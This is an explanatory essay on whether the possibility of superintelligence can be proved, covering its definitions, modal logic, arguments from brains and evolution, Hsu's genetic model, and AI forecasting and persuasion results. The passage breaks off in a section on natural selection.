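# Can the Possibility of Superintelligence Be Proved?

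## What would have to be proved?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The term usually refers to a future artificial intelligence (AI), but it could also apply to an altered brain or some other kind of mind. The literature on the idea goes back to the 1960s, and AI laboratories now plan for such systems, but people still disagree about whether one could exist.

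"Superintelligence is possible" can express many different claims. It may mean that the idea contains no contradiction, or that a laboratory could build such a system with the money and chips it could get. The system may have to outperform one gifted person or a whole scientific field. People also use "proved" for anything from a theorem to a guess based on a trend.

### Definitions

The oldest definition still in wide use comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine therefore has to surpass the best individual at each activity, including the best lawyer at arguing and the best mathematician at calculating. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good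 argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

Taken literally, "all" makes the definition impossible to satisfy, because a person can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly and no machine can far surpass perfect play. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, avoids this problem by rating performance as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where optimal means that nothing could do better. A system is a superintelligence if, in each cognitive domain, it is either strongly superhuman or optimal. Most other writers do much the same by writing "virtually all".

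The philosopher Nick Bostrom used looser wording like this from the start. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted wisdom and dealing with other people among these fields, as well as creative work in science. Such an intellect could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

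Bostrom kept this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and distinguished speed, collective and quality forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that splits into parts. It must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, so by definition no large organisation today qualifies. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

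A proof would have to show very different things for different forms of superintelligence. For the speed form, it is enough to show that something could run the processes of a human mind much faster, with no new kind of thought. For the quality form, a proof must show that there is a better kind of thinking than the human kind, and it is much less clear what would count as showing that. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the others, since a fast mind, for example, would have plenty of time to design a better one. This is a prediction about how research would go, and a proof for the speed form carries over to the quality form only if the prediction is right.

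*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It roughly specifies such a group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably beat them, and do so perhaps ten or more times faster. If the group has 20,000 members, the system must outdo 200,000 person-years of expert work within about a year.

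Freezing the experts' tools at 2010 keeps the threshold from rising as technology improves, since people with better tools get more done. Without a fixed date, the experts could in the extreme case build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system counts as an ASI only if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people, but they decide against it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also compares machines with groups, requiring a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise.

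A system that met DeepMind's threshold would also beat any single person at nearly everything, because Genewein and colleagues count the best individual's work among the things the group can achieve. The reverse does not hold, since a machine could outperform every individual mathematician but not the mathematics profession as a whole. The definitions also differ on what counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of running copies, while Bostrom's 1998 definition requires an intellect, so a large, well-run group of human-level programs might meet DeepMind's threshold but not Bostrom's definition.

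### Logical possibility, physical possibility and feasibility

The word "cannot" can refer to very different obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast.

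For the two wider senses there are standard definitions, which Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2007), in *The Epistemology of Modality*, set out. A proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Feasibility is narrower: people could bring the thing about on purpose with resources they could obtain. Practical possibilities of this sort lie inside the physical ones, and the physical ones lie inside the logical ones, which gives a chain of implications:

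$$\text{feasible} \Rightarrow \text{physically possible} \Rightarrow \text{logically possible}$$

Anything practically possible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible. The reverse does not hold, since a perpetual-motion machine is logically possible but physically impossible. Building something on purpose therefore proves that it is possible in all three senses, while finding a contradiction in its definition rules out all three. Showing that no laboratory could ever afford to build a superintelligence would not show that it is physically impossible.

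*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses two examples to distinguish feasibility from physical possibility. The first is a waterfall whose water goes through exactly the configurations that Niagara Falls went through in the last ten minutes. This is physically possible, since Niagara has just done it, but people may never manage to reproduce it on purpose. The phrase "Niagara for the last ten minutes" identifies the configurations without specifying where each bit of water has to go, and nobody has a practical way to work out those positions from the phrase. Even with a very detailed list of positions, the flow is chaotic, so a tiny error at the start would grow until the copy no longer resembled the original.

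The other example needs no physics. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any input, from a password to a whole film, into a short string of digits, and the output of a good one gives no usable hint of the input. If somebody computed a hash from an input, then an input that produces this hash certainly exists, but finding one can be very hard. With a 256-bit hash and no known weakness in the function, a searcher can do little better than try inputs one after another, and should expect around $2^{256}$ tries, or about $10^{77}$.

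AI Impacts thinks that such obstacles do not apply to superhuman AI, and therefore treats its physical possibility as strong evidence that people could create it. This is convincing for the waterfall, which is hard because the target is one exact configuration, whereas presumably many designs would perform well enough to be superintelligent. It is less convincing for the hash, where the search is hopeless even though many inputs would usually work and anyone can check a candidate instantly. A large target helps only if the searchers can tell when they are getting closer. AI developers apparently can, since they improve mediocre systems, whereas a nearly correct hash input is useless. But people learned this from the search so far. It does not follow from physical possibility, and nothing guarantees that developers will still be able to tell all the way to superintelligence.

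Some physicists draw a related distinction within physics. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposes restating the fundamental theories as claims about which transformations can be caused to happen and which cannot. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) distinguishes a process that the laws of motion permit from a task that is possible. A task is possible only if the laws allow, to any desired accuracy, an object that performs the task and remains able to perform it again. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) states the condition as there being no finite bound on accuracy or reliability. Ten minutes of Niagara therefore prove that the laws permit the process without, by themselves, proving that any device could repeat it on demand.

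This notion requires repeatability but sets no budget or date, so it falls between bare physical possibility and feasibility. It is probably closer to what most people mean when they argue about superintelligence, since few of them would be satisfied with a proof that atoms might form one by chance, once in the history of the universe.

"Possible" can also describe what the evidence leaves open. In the encyclopedia's example, "Fred cannot be the killer" means that the known facts rule Fred out. In this sense, a thing is possible as long as nothing known excludes it. While a mathematical conjecture is open, for example, both it and its negation are possible for all anyone knows, even though on the usual view of mathematics one of the two could not have been true under any circumstances. Similarly, "for all anyone knows, superintelligence is possible" can be correct even if a law of nature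 forbids it.

### Instances, constructions, non-constructive proofs and evidence

The best support for a claim of possibility is an actual instance, or existence proof. It works because of a simple principle of modal logic, the logic of "must" and "can". Write $\Box p$ for "necessarily $p$" and $\Diamond p$ for "possibly $p$", where $\Diamond p$ means $\neg\Box\neg p$: it is not necessary that $p$ is false. The objective kinds of necessity, as Mallozzi and colleagues explain, obey the axiom $\Box p \to p$, since whatever must be true is true. Put $\neg p$ in place of $p$ and the axiom becomes $\Box\neg p \to \neg p$. Turn that implication around and it becomes

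$$p \to \neg\Box\neg p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \to \Diamond p.$$

Anything that exists is possible, so a single example of superintelligence would prove that superintelligence is possible. It would not prove that superintelligence could be produced in other ways. Birds, for instance, prove that flight is physically possible, but not that people can build an aircraft. People would also have to recognise the example as superintelligent, which may be hard if it is cleverer than they are.

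A construction is a method together with a proof that it works. In chess, for example, the official rules end games that go on too long without progress, so every game is finite. A program can therefore play perfectly, in principle, by following every line of play to its end and then working backwards, choosing at each position the move with the best result the player can force. A competent student could write this program in an afternoon. The construction is complete and correct, but it is no evidence that anyone could run the program, because there are far too many lines of play for any computer to finish calculating even the first move.

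A non-constructive proof shows that something exists without showing how to find or make it. For example, the 256-bit hash has $2^{256}$ possible values, so among any $2^{256}+1$ different inputs at least two must share a value, but this proof doesn't identify which two. Someone might similarly prove that some program of a certain length is superintelligent. If the program were small and fast enough for a real machine, the proof could establish physical as well as logical possibility, but engineers still wouldn't know which program to build.

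Most of the published case for superintelligence is evidence that makes the claim likely, which is weaker than proof. AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is "very likely" to be physically possible, because the human species exists, because there is little reason to think that brains are near the limit, and because machines have advantages in speed and size. Its "superhuman AI" is a modest target, a set of systems that together match people on virtually all tasks and substantially beat them on some. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the strong correlation between computing power and AI capability, and concludes that the balance of evidence is against progress stopping at the level of the most capable humans. Such evidence can be good enough for a company or government to plan around without waiting for a proof, but someone who accepts all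 of it can still deny the conclusion without contradiction.

### Mathematical proof and the physical world

A mathematical proof establishes that a conclusion follows from certain premises. Mathematicians can adopt premises about numbers as axioms, but a conclusion about brains or computers needs at least one premise about the physical world, which only observation can support. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives the usual reasons why such support never amounts to proof: a physical theory generalises without limit from a finite collection of experiences, and two different theories may both be wholly satisfactory. If two such theories disagree about what can exist, a conclusion derived from either is as uncertain as the theory itself.

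The most important premise in the debate about superintelligence concerns computability. A function is computable if a fixed, finite list of mechanical steps gives the right answer for every input in a finite time. Alan Turing made this definition precise in 1936 with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. An ordinary computer can do the same until its memory runs out.

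Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed interpreter program, so switching between them adds at most a constant to the length of programs. Some exactly stated problems have no program that solves them. The best known is deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Many other problems, such as playing perfect chess, are computable but hopelessly impractical.

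Here is how the premise enters an argument:

1. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
2. A human brain is a finite physical system.
3. Therefore some program behaves as that brain does.

Line 3 follows necessarily from lines 1 and 2, but line 1 is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which is a conjecture about nature. Genewein and colleagues make a very similar assumption, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources, and describe it as widely accepted though not entirely undisputed. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can reproduce.

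Arguments against the possibility of superintelligence also depend on premises about the world. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, not merely distant, because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that engineers would have to model to produce it. That premise needs its own support. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that people cannot build a mind better than a human one in software. It does not show that the idea is contradictory or that a law of nature forbids such a mind.

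### The burden of proof

When neither side can prove its case outright, each tends to place the burden of proof on the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports no principled argument why AI capability would stop improving once it reaches the level of the best humans, which in effect leaves sceptics to produce one. AI Impacts infers feasibility from physical possibility "in the absence of other evident defeaters", meaning other known reasons the inference might fail.

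The absence of known obstacles is evidence that superintelligence is possible only to the extent that the search for obstacles was thorough. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room there is above human performance. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, as summarised by Mallozzi and colleagues, raises a more general worry. He compares judgements about possibility to eyesight, which is good for nearby things and bad for distant ones. He thinks these judgements are reliable for everyday matters, such as whether the couch could stand on the other side of the room, and unreliable for matters remote from everyday life. The judgement that superintelligence is obviously possible is among the most remote.

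Anyone who says that superintelligence has been proved possible or impossible has to supply the proof. For more modest claims, the burden depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the laws of nature allow something that beats any single person at nearly everything, the sceptic has the harder job of showing that a limit happens to fall at or just above the best human performance in a great many unrelated fields. If the claim is that people could build an ASI as DeepMind defines it, the proponent has much more to show, because the threshold lies far above any individual and the answer also depends on cost, coordination and time.

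### A chess program as a worked example

Chess is a useful case because nobody disputes that machines play it better than people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does so. Its table rates the chess computer Deep Blue as "virtuoso", equal to at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the later programs Stockfish and AlphaZero one level higher, as "superhuman", because they outperform everyone. All three are narrow systems. ASI has a separate cell for general systems, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) marks as not yet achieved when it reproduces the upper rows of the table.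 *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI, meaning a machine that is superhuman in restricted uses and far below human ability elsewhere.

People built Stockfish on purpose, and it runs on a home computer, so it proves that a narrow superhuman system is feasible and therefore also physically and logically possible. It doesn't prove that a system could meet the other definitions, since Stockfish cannot write a letter or diagnose an illness. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as ASI. Newer and broader systems need a separate assessment. The table lists what someone would have to supply for the wider definitions.

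| Definition | What the system must beat | Logically possible? | Physically possible? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow superhuman system (Stockfish) | Every person, at chess | Yes, because it exists | Yes, because it exists | Yes, because people built it |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | The best person at each intellectual activity | Not if "all" includes tic-tac-toe; otherwise needs a consistent definition | Needs an instance, or a derivation from well-supported physics | Needs a working machine, or a design that people could afford to build |
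| Bostrom: superintelligence | The best human brains, in practically every field | Needs a consistent definition | As for Good; for the speed form, a much faster human-like mind is enough | As for Good |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology, in about a tenth of the time | Needs a consistent definition | As for Good, but beating one person at a time is not enough | As for Good, at the scale of a whole research field |

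## Do human brains show that greater intelligence is possible?

The most common argument for the possibility of superintelligence starts from the undisputed fact that brains exist. The careful version from AI Impacts, mentioned earlier, adds that nobody knows of a reason to think brains are near the limit of possible intelligence, and that machines would have advantages brains lack. It concludes that intelligence above the human level is very likely to be physically possible.

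The first premise is that the existence of humans proves human-level intelligence is possible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes the same point in a 2022 blog post (Bengio, in *Superintelligence*), calling people "living proof that some level of intelligence is possible".

But no single brain is human-level by AI Impacts' definition, which requires a system to match the best people at virtually everything. A good surgeon may be a bad poet. If a brain had room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine that could do every career would need far more storage, and might be impossible to build for the cost of one brain. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example of human-level intelligence, and counts the cost of a task as the labour of the person who does it, not the upkeep of humanity.

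This makes the proof work, but it now applies to billions of separate brains, each good at a few things. Even a single mind that only matched the best human in every field, from surgery to poetry, would be new. No law of nature seems to forbid such a mind, since a large enough machine could hold many specialists, but the step from humanity to a single mind is also an inference.

### Why existence says little about ease

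People produce new brains by having children, but as AI Impacts points out, this does not straightforwardly imply that they could produce a different kind of system that is equally intelligent. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have tried to fill this gap in the argument by reasoning that if evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, competent engineers should be able to produce it too.

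Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, identify a problem with this. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Now suppose instead that it takes extraordinary luck and evolves on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it happened. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would find that all of them had won, whatever the odds. Writing $E$ for the observation that intelligence evolved here, Bayes' rule gives

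$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid E)}{P(\text{hard}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{easy})}{P(E\mid \text{hard})}.$$

The dispute is about the last fraction. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every such being observes $E$ in either case, so the fraction is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The fraction then becomes about $10^{1000}$, which settles the matter in favour of "easy" without any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

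Other facts about evolution are more informative, because the selection effect does not guarantee them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows both evolved memory and tool use separately from the human line, so these abilities are probably not very hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. But nervous systems may have evolved only once, and no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

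An evolutionary step is hard if the expected wait for it is longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to be spaced roughly evenly, even if some are much harder than others. Two hard steps in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated would therefore be a remarkable coincidence, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one. They conclude that the evolutionary record gives the argument moderate support at best, unless one accepts the Self-Indication Assumption.

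Engineers could not simply rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. More efficient search would reduce the computation needed by an unknown amount.

All of this concerns feasibility. Even one success in $10^{1000}$ planets would prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible.

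### What holds brains back

Many of the known limits on human brains come from the body rather than from a limit on intelligence itself. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain makes up 2 percent of a person's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories the body burns at rest. In newborns, the brain's share of those calories is 65 percent. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. A machine that runs on mains electricity isn't limited by the body's energy supply or the size of the birth canal.

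Wiring is a further constraint, because larger brains need longer connections, which delay signals. A thicker axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal, is faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40 percent. Primates have an advantage because most of their neurons stay small as their brains grow. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

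Neurons cannot shrink much further, though. They produce their signals with ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. An axon about 150 to 200 nanometres across has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who worked on these calculations, expects diminishing returns from devoting more resources to brains, rather than a hard limit like the speed of light.

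These findings support the claim that intelligence above the human level is possible, but mainly for minds made of something other than brain tissue. They count against reaching it with bigger or denser brains of the same kind. They also don't show how much intelligence would rise if a constraint were removed. A brain with twice the energy, for example, might be only slightly more intelligent.

The difference between chimpanzees and humans is some evidence that greater intelligence is possible. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one and has much the same kinds of cells, but only humans have developed algebra and spacecraft. If brain improvements had stopped bringing large gains at the ape level, the later growth should have made little difference. Humans also went from the first farms to computers in roughly 10,000 years, so evolution had little time to improve the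 brain after it became good enough for science. It would be surprising if the first species able to do science were also the most intelligent possible.

However, the gap in achievements exaggerates the gap between individual minds. Humans inherit language and thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and someone who grew up without them would not invent algebra. Language may also be a one-time gain for a species, with no comparable gain available at higher levels of intelligence.

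### Hsu's genetic argument

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that even brains made of ordinary neurons could be much more intelligent than today's human brains. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he assumes that thousands of genetic variants each affect cognitive ability slightly, and that their effects roughly add up.

The simplest case has $N = 10{,}000$ variants with equal effects. Each person has the favourable version of each one with probability $p = 1/2$, independently of the others, and each variant counts once (real people carry two copies of most genes). The number of favourable variants then has

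$$\text{mean}=Np=5{,}000,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{Np(1-p)}=50.$$

Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the mean. That is 100 standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points at 15 points each. In a popular version of the argument, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* in Nautilus, Hsu writes of IQs "of order 1,000" and admits that the scores may be meaningless in this range.

Chance will never produce such a person, because the probability is $2^{-10{,}000}$, or about 1 in $10^{3010}$. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and the model's expected best among them has some 5,335 favourable variants, about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. Everyone in human history has therefore fallen within a narrow band around the middle of the possible range.

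The figure of 100 depends on the convenient choice of $p$. The perfect genome stands $\sqrt{N(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. Elsewhere in the paper, Hsu supposes that the unfavourable versions are rare, at about 10 percent. The average person then has 9,000 favourable variants, the standard deviation is 30, and the perfect genome is only 33 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate of 10,000 variants is also shaky, since the signal behind it was smaller than the statistical noise. But the argument doesn't depend on these exact numbers. Even 1,000 variants with $p = 1/2$ would put the perfect genome about 32 standard deviations above the mean, and Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann at perhaps 6.

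The assumption that genetic effects add up matters more. In support, Hsu notes that relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and says this suggests, without proving, that interactions between genes are small. We can also expect effects to add up among living people if the unfavourable versions of genes are rare, because any particular pair of them then seldom occurs in the same person, so interactions add little to the differences between people.

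That is evidence about the range in which people fall. In the version with rare unfavourable variants, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 of them, and the perfect genome has none. Suppose simple addition predicts a score of $x$ standard deviations, but the true score is $10(1-e^{-x/10})$. Someone with $x = 3$ scores 2.6, and that gap would be easy to miss, especially as test makers adjust IQ scores to fit a bell curve. Someone with $x = 100$ scores 10. A brain grown from the perfect genome would also have the same noisy axons as everyone else's, and some variants that help thinking may damage health.

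Hsu's best reply comes from farming, where breeders have pushed traits far outside their natural range. After more than 100 generations of selection, the maize strains bred for high and for low oil content differ by about 32 of the original population's standard deviations. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. But egg-laying also has a ceiling, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg.

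The more modest claim that some possible genomes would produce people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived survives these objections fairly well. In the simple model, such a person would need to be about 7 standard deviations above average. Hsu believes that some genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person, which would take 12 standard deviations, or 5,600 favourable variants out of 10,000. It would be a strange coincidence if the effects stopped adding up exactly at the level of the most intelligent person so far.

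### How far away is the ceiling?

People already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. Besides tic-tac-toe, AI Impacts mentions everyday tasks, such as choosing lunch from a menu, where people already get most of the available value. A machine could still do these tasks faster or more cheaply. The more such tasks there are, the harder it is for any system to far outperform people at virtually everything.

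The computer scientist Toby Walsh raises a more general doubt. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, accepts that machines will surpass people and finds no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near a limit. But Walsh sees equally little reason to think that the limits are far above it. If each round of improvement adds half as much as the one before, for example, a system may improve forever without ever doubling its original intelligence:

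$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=2.$$

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that the limits certainly exist but may be too distant to matter in practice, and that shrinking gains need not add up to a finite total:

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots=\infty.$$

Both sums are correct, but neither is evidence about minds. Even the one that grows without limit needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Yampolskiy's reply shows that the ceiling could be far away, which Walsh never denied. Walsh's doubt only slightly weakens the claim that something could be smarter than people, but it does more to weaken the claim that something could be *far* smarter, which the definition of superintelligence requires.

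In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so machines can't be ranked above people on a single scale. He says that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of acorns, which no person could do. If so, "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

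In people, mental abilities tend to go together. A study of more than 100,000 American ninth-graders, which Hsu cites in Nautilus, found that those who did well in mathematics also tended to do well in verbal and spatial tests. This need not hold for machines or animals such as squirrels, so Kelly may well be right that there is no universal scale of intelligence. But the definitions of superintelligence do not need one, because a system that beats people at mathematics, law and virtually everything else is ahead however the abilities are weighted.

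Kelly's better objection is that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. That is true when resources are fixed, but a machine with a thousand times the resources of a brain could include a thousand specialists, and it would only have to beat each human specialist, not each specialist machine. Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. In chess, at least, they are not, because computers play better than any human.

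### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines far outperform people at chess because chess rewards speed, and that relatively few real-world tasks do. Many other tasks, they say, have a high "irreducible error" because events themselves are random, and people already perform close to the best achievable level. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

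AI forecasting systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

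Machine scores would cluster at the human level if people were near the ceiling, but also if the machines were copying people. Many of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the current price. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that demonstrably beat the price. The prediction about forecasting has held up so far, but the reason will remain unclear until some forecaster reliably beats the market or a great many better-informed ones fail to.

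The prediction has held up less well for persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for political positions in text chats. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers checked five to ten months later, though the AI systems were still slightly ahead.

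This advantage came from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people's main weakness is speed, but it also shows that speed matters in a field where both writers thought people were near the limit.

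Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the experiments barely test that. In the closest one, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus, since people often give to charity willingly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) describes both predictions as falsified or soon to be, which goes too far. But anyone citing persuasion as an example of a human ceiling now has to limit the claim to persuading people to do things seriously against their interests.

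### Why the inference is induction

The argument from brains is not a deduction, because its premises don't guarantee its conclusion. Even if nobody knows of a limit near the human level, there could be one. A general rule such as "whenever one level of intelligence is possible, a higher level is possible too" would fix the logic. But the rule fails for tic-tac-toe, and applied repeatedly it would mean that intelligence has no maximum, which is hard to reconcile with the physical limits on computation. A usable premise has to state roughly where the limits lie compared with people, and only evidence can support that.

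The laws of nature very likely allow a mind that is better than every individual person at most intellectual work. This is a modest conclusion, and the evidence for it is strong. If humans were already as good as possible in nearly every field, something would have to explain the coincidence. Natural selection might explain it for skills such as recognising faces, which mattered for so long that it may have pushed them close to their limits. It cannot explain the same thing for algebra or chip design, because nobody's ancestors survived by being good at those.

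Human brains provide weaker evidence for larger increases in intelligence. Hsu's model is believable a few standard deviations beyond von Neumann but speculative at 100. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one large step was possible, but doesn't show that another is. Bengio is similarly confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, but far from certain that they can build AI "wildly" smarter. Comparisons between individual brains offer even less support for DeepMind's threshold, which requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts working together.

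## Has anything smarter than a human been found in nature?

A living superintelligence would be stronger evidence than any inference from ordinary brains. It would have to be far better than people at every kind of intellectual work, since many things in nature already beat people at a single kind.

### Animals

The best-known case is a chimpanzee named Ayumu. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) compared Ayumu and his mother, Ai, with nine university students. Five numerals appeared scattered across a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Random guessing would succeed about once in 120 tries. The shortest display is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen.

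The students did worse as the display time got shorter. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed, and was still about 79 percent at 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

But Ayumu had practised much more than the students. Each chimpanzee had trained on similar tasks and then did ten test sessions, while each student did one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched Ayumu after practice. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two students 15,000 trials with the 650-millisecond display. By the end the students got 100 and 98 percent right, and the improvement carried over to 210 milliseconds. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, a correction of his earlier blog post, says they ended up better than Ayumu. The original claim also depended on a single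 animal, since Ai did worse than the average student.

Even a genuine record would have covered only one task. The young chimpanzees that did so well with numerals were worse than people at imitation and at matching things across the senses, according to *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009). A review by Read, Manrique and Walker, *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, puts chimpanzee working memory at about two items, compared with about seven for people.

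Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* repeats the claim about chimpanzee memory, but sensibly adds that nobody takes such narrow advantages as evidence that people aren't intelligent. An animal that really does beat people at a task, like the squirrel at remembering where it hid thousands of acorns, shows that the human brain is not at the limit for that task. But no known animal comes near people at mathematics, law or engineering.

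### Exceptional people

John von Neumann did important work in pure mathematics, quantum mechanics, game theory and computing, and people often mention him as the nearest thing to a superhuman mind. But he was human, so he cannot have been smarter than the best human. A superintelligence would have to surpass what he could do. He was also not the best human at everything, since any chess grandmaster would have beaten him.

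People like von Neumann show how much minds can differ without any change in their basic design. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out that getting from the average person to Einstein took no further evolution, only random variation in existing structures. He suggests a scale on which chimpanzees score 60, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. The numbers are illustrative, but he is right that a small biological difference can make a very large difference to what someone achieves.

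### Natural selection

Natural selection has produced bacteria and brains, while engineers cannot yet build even a bacterium from raw chemicals. In the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander describes evolution as an optimiser, a process that pushes relentlessly towards one result, in this case reproductive success.

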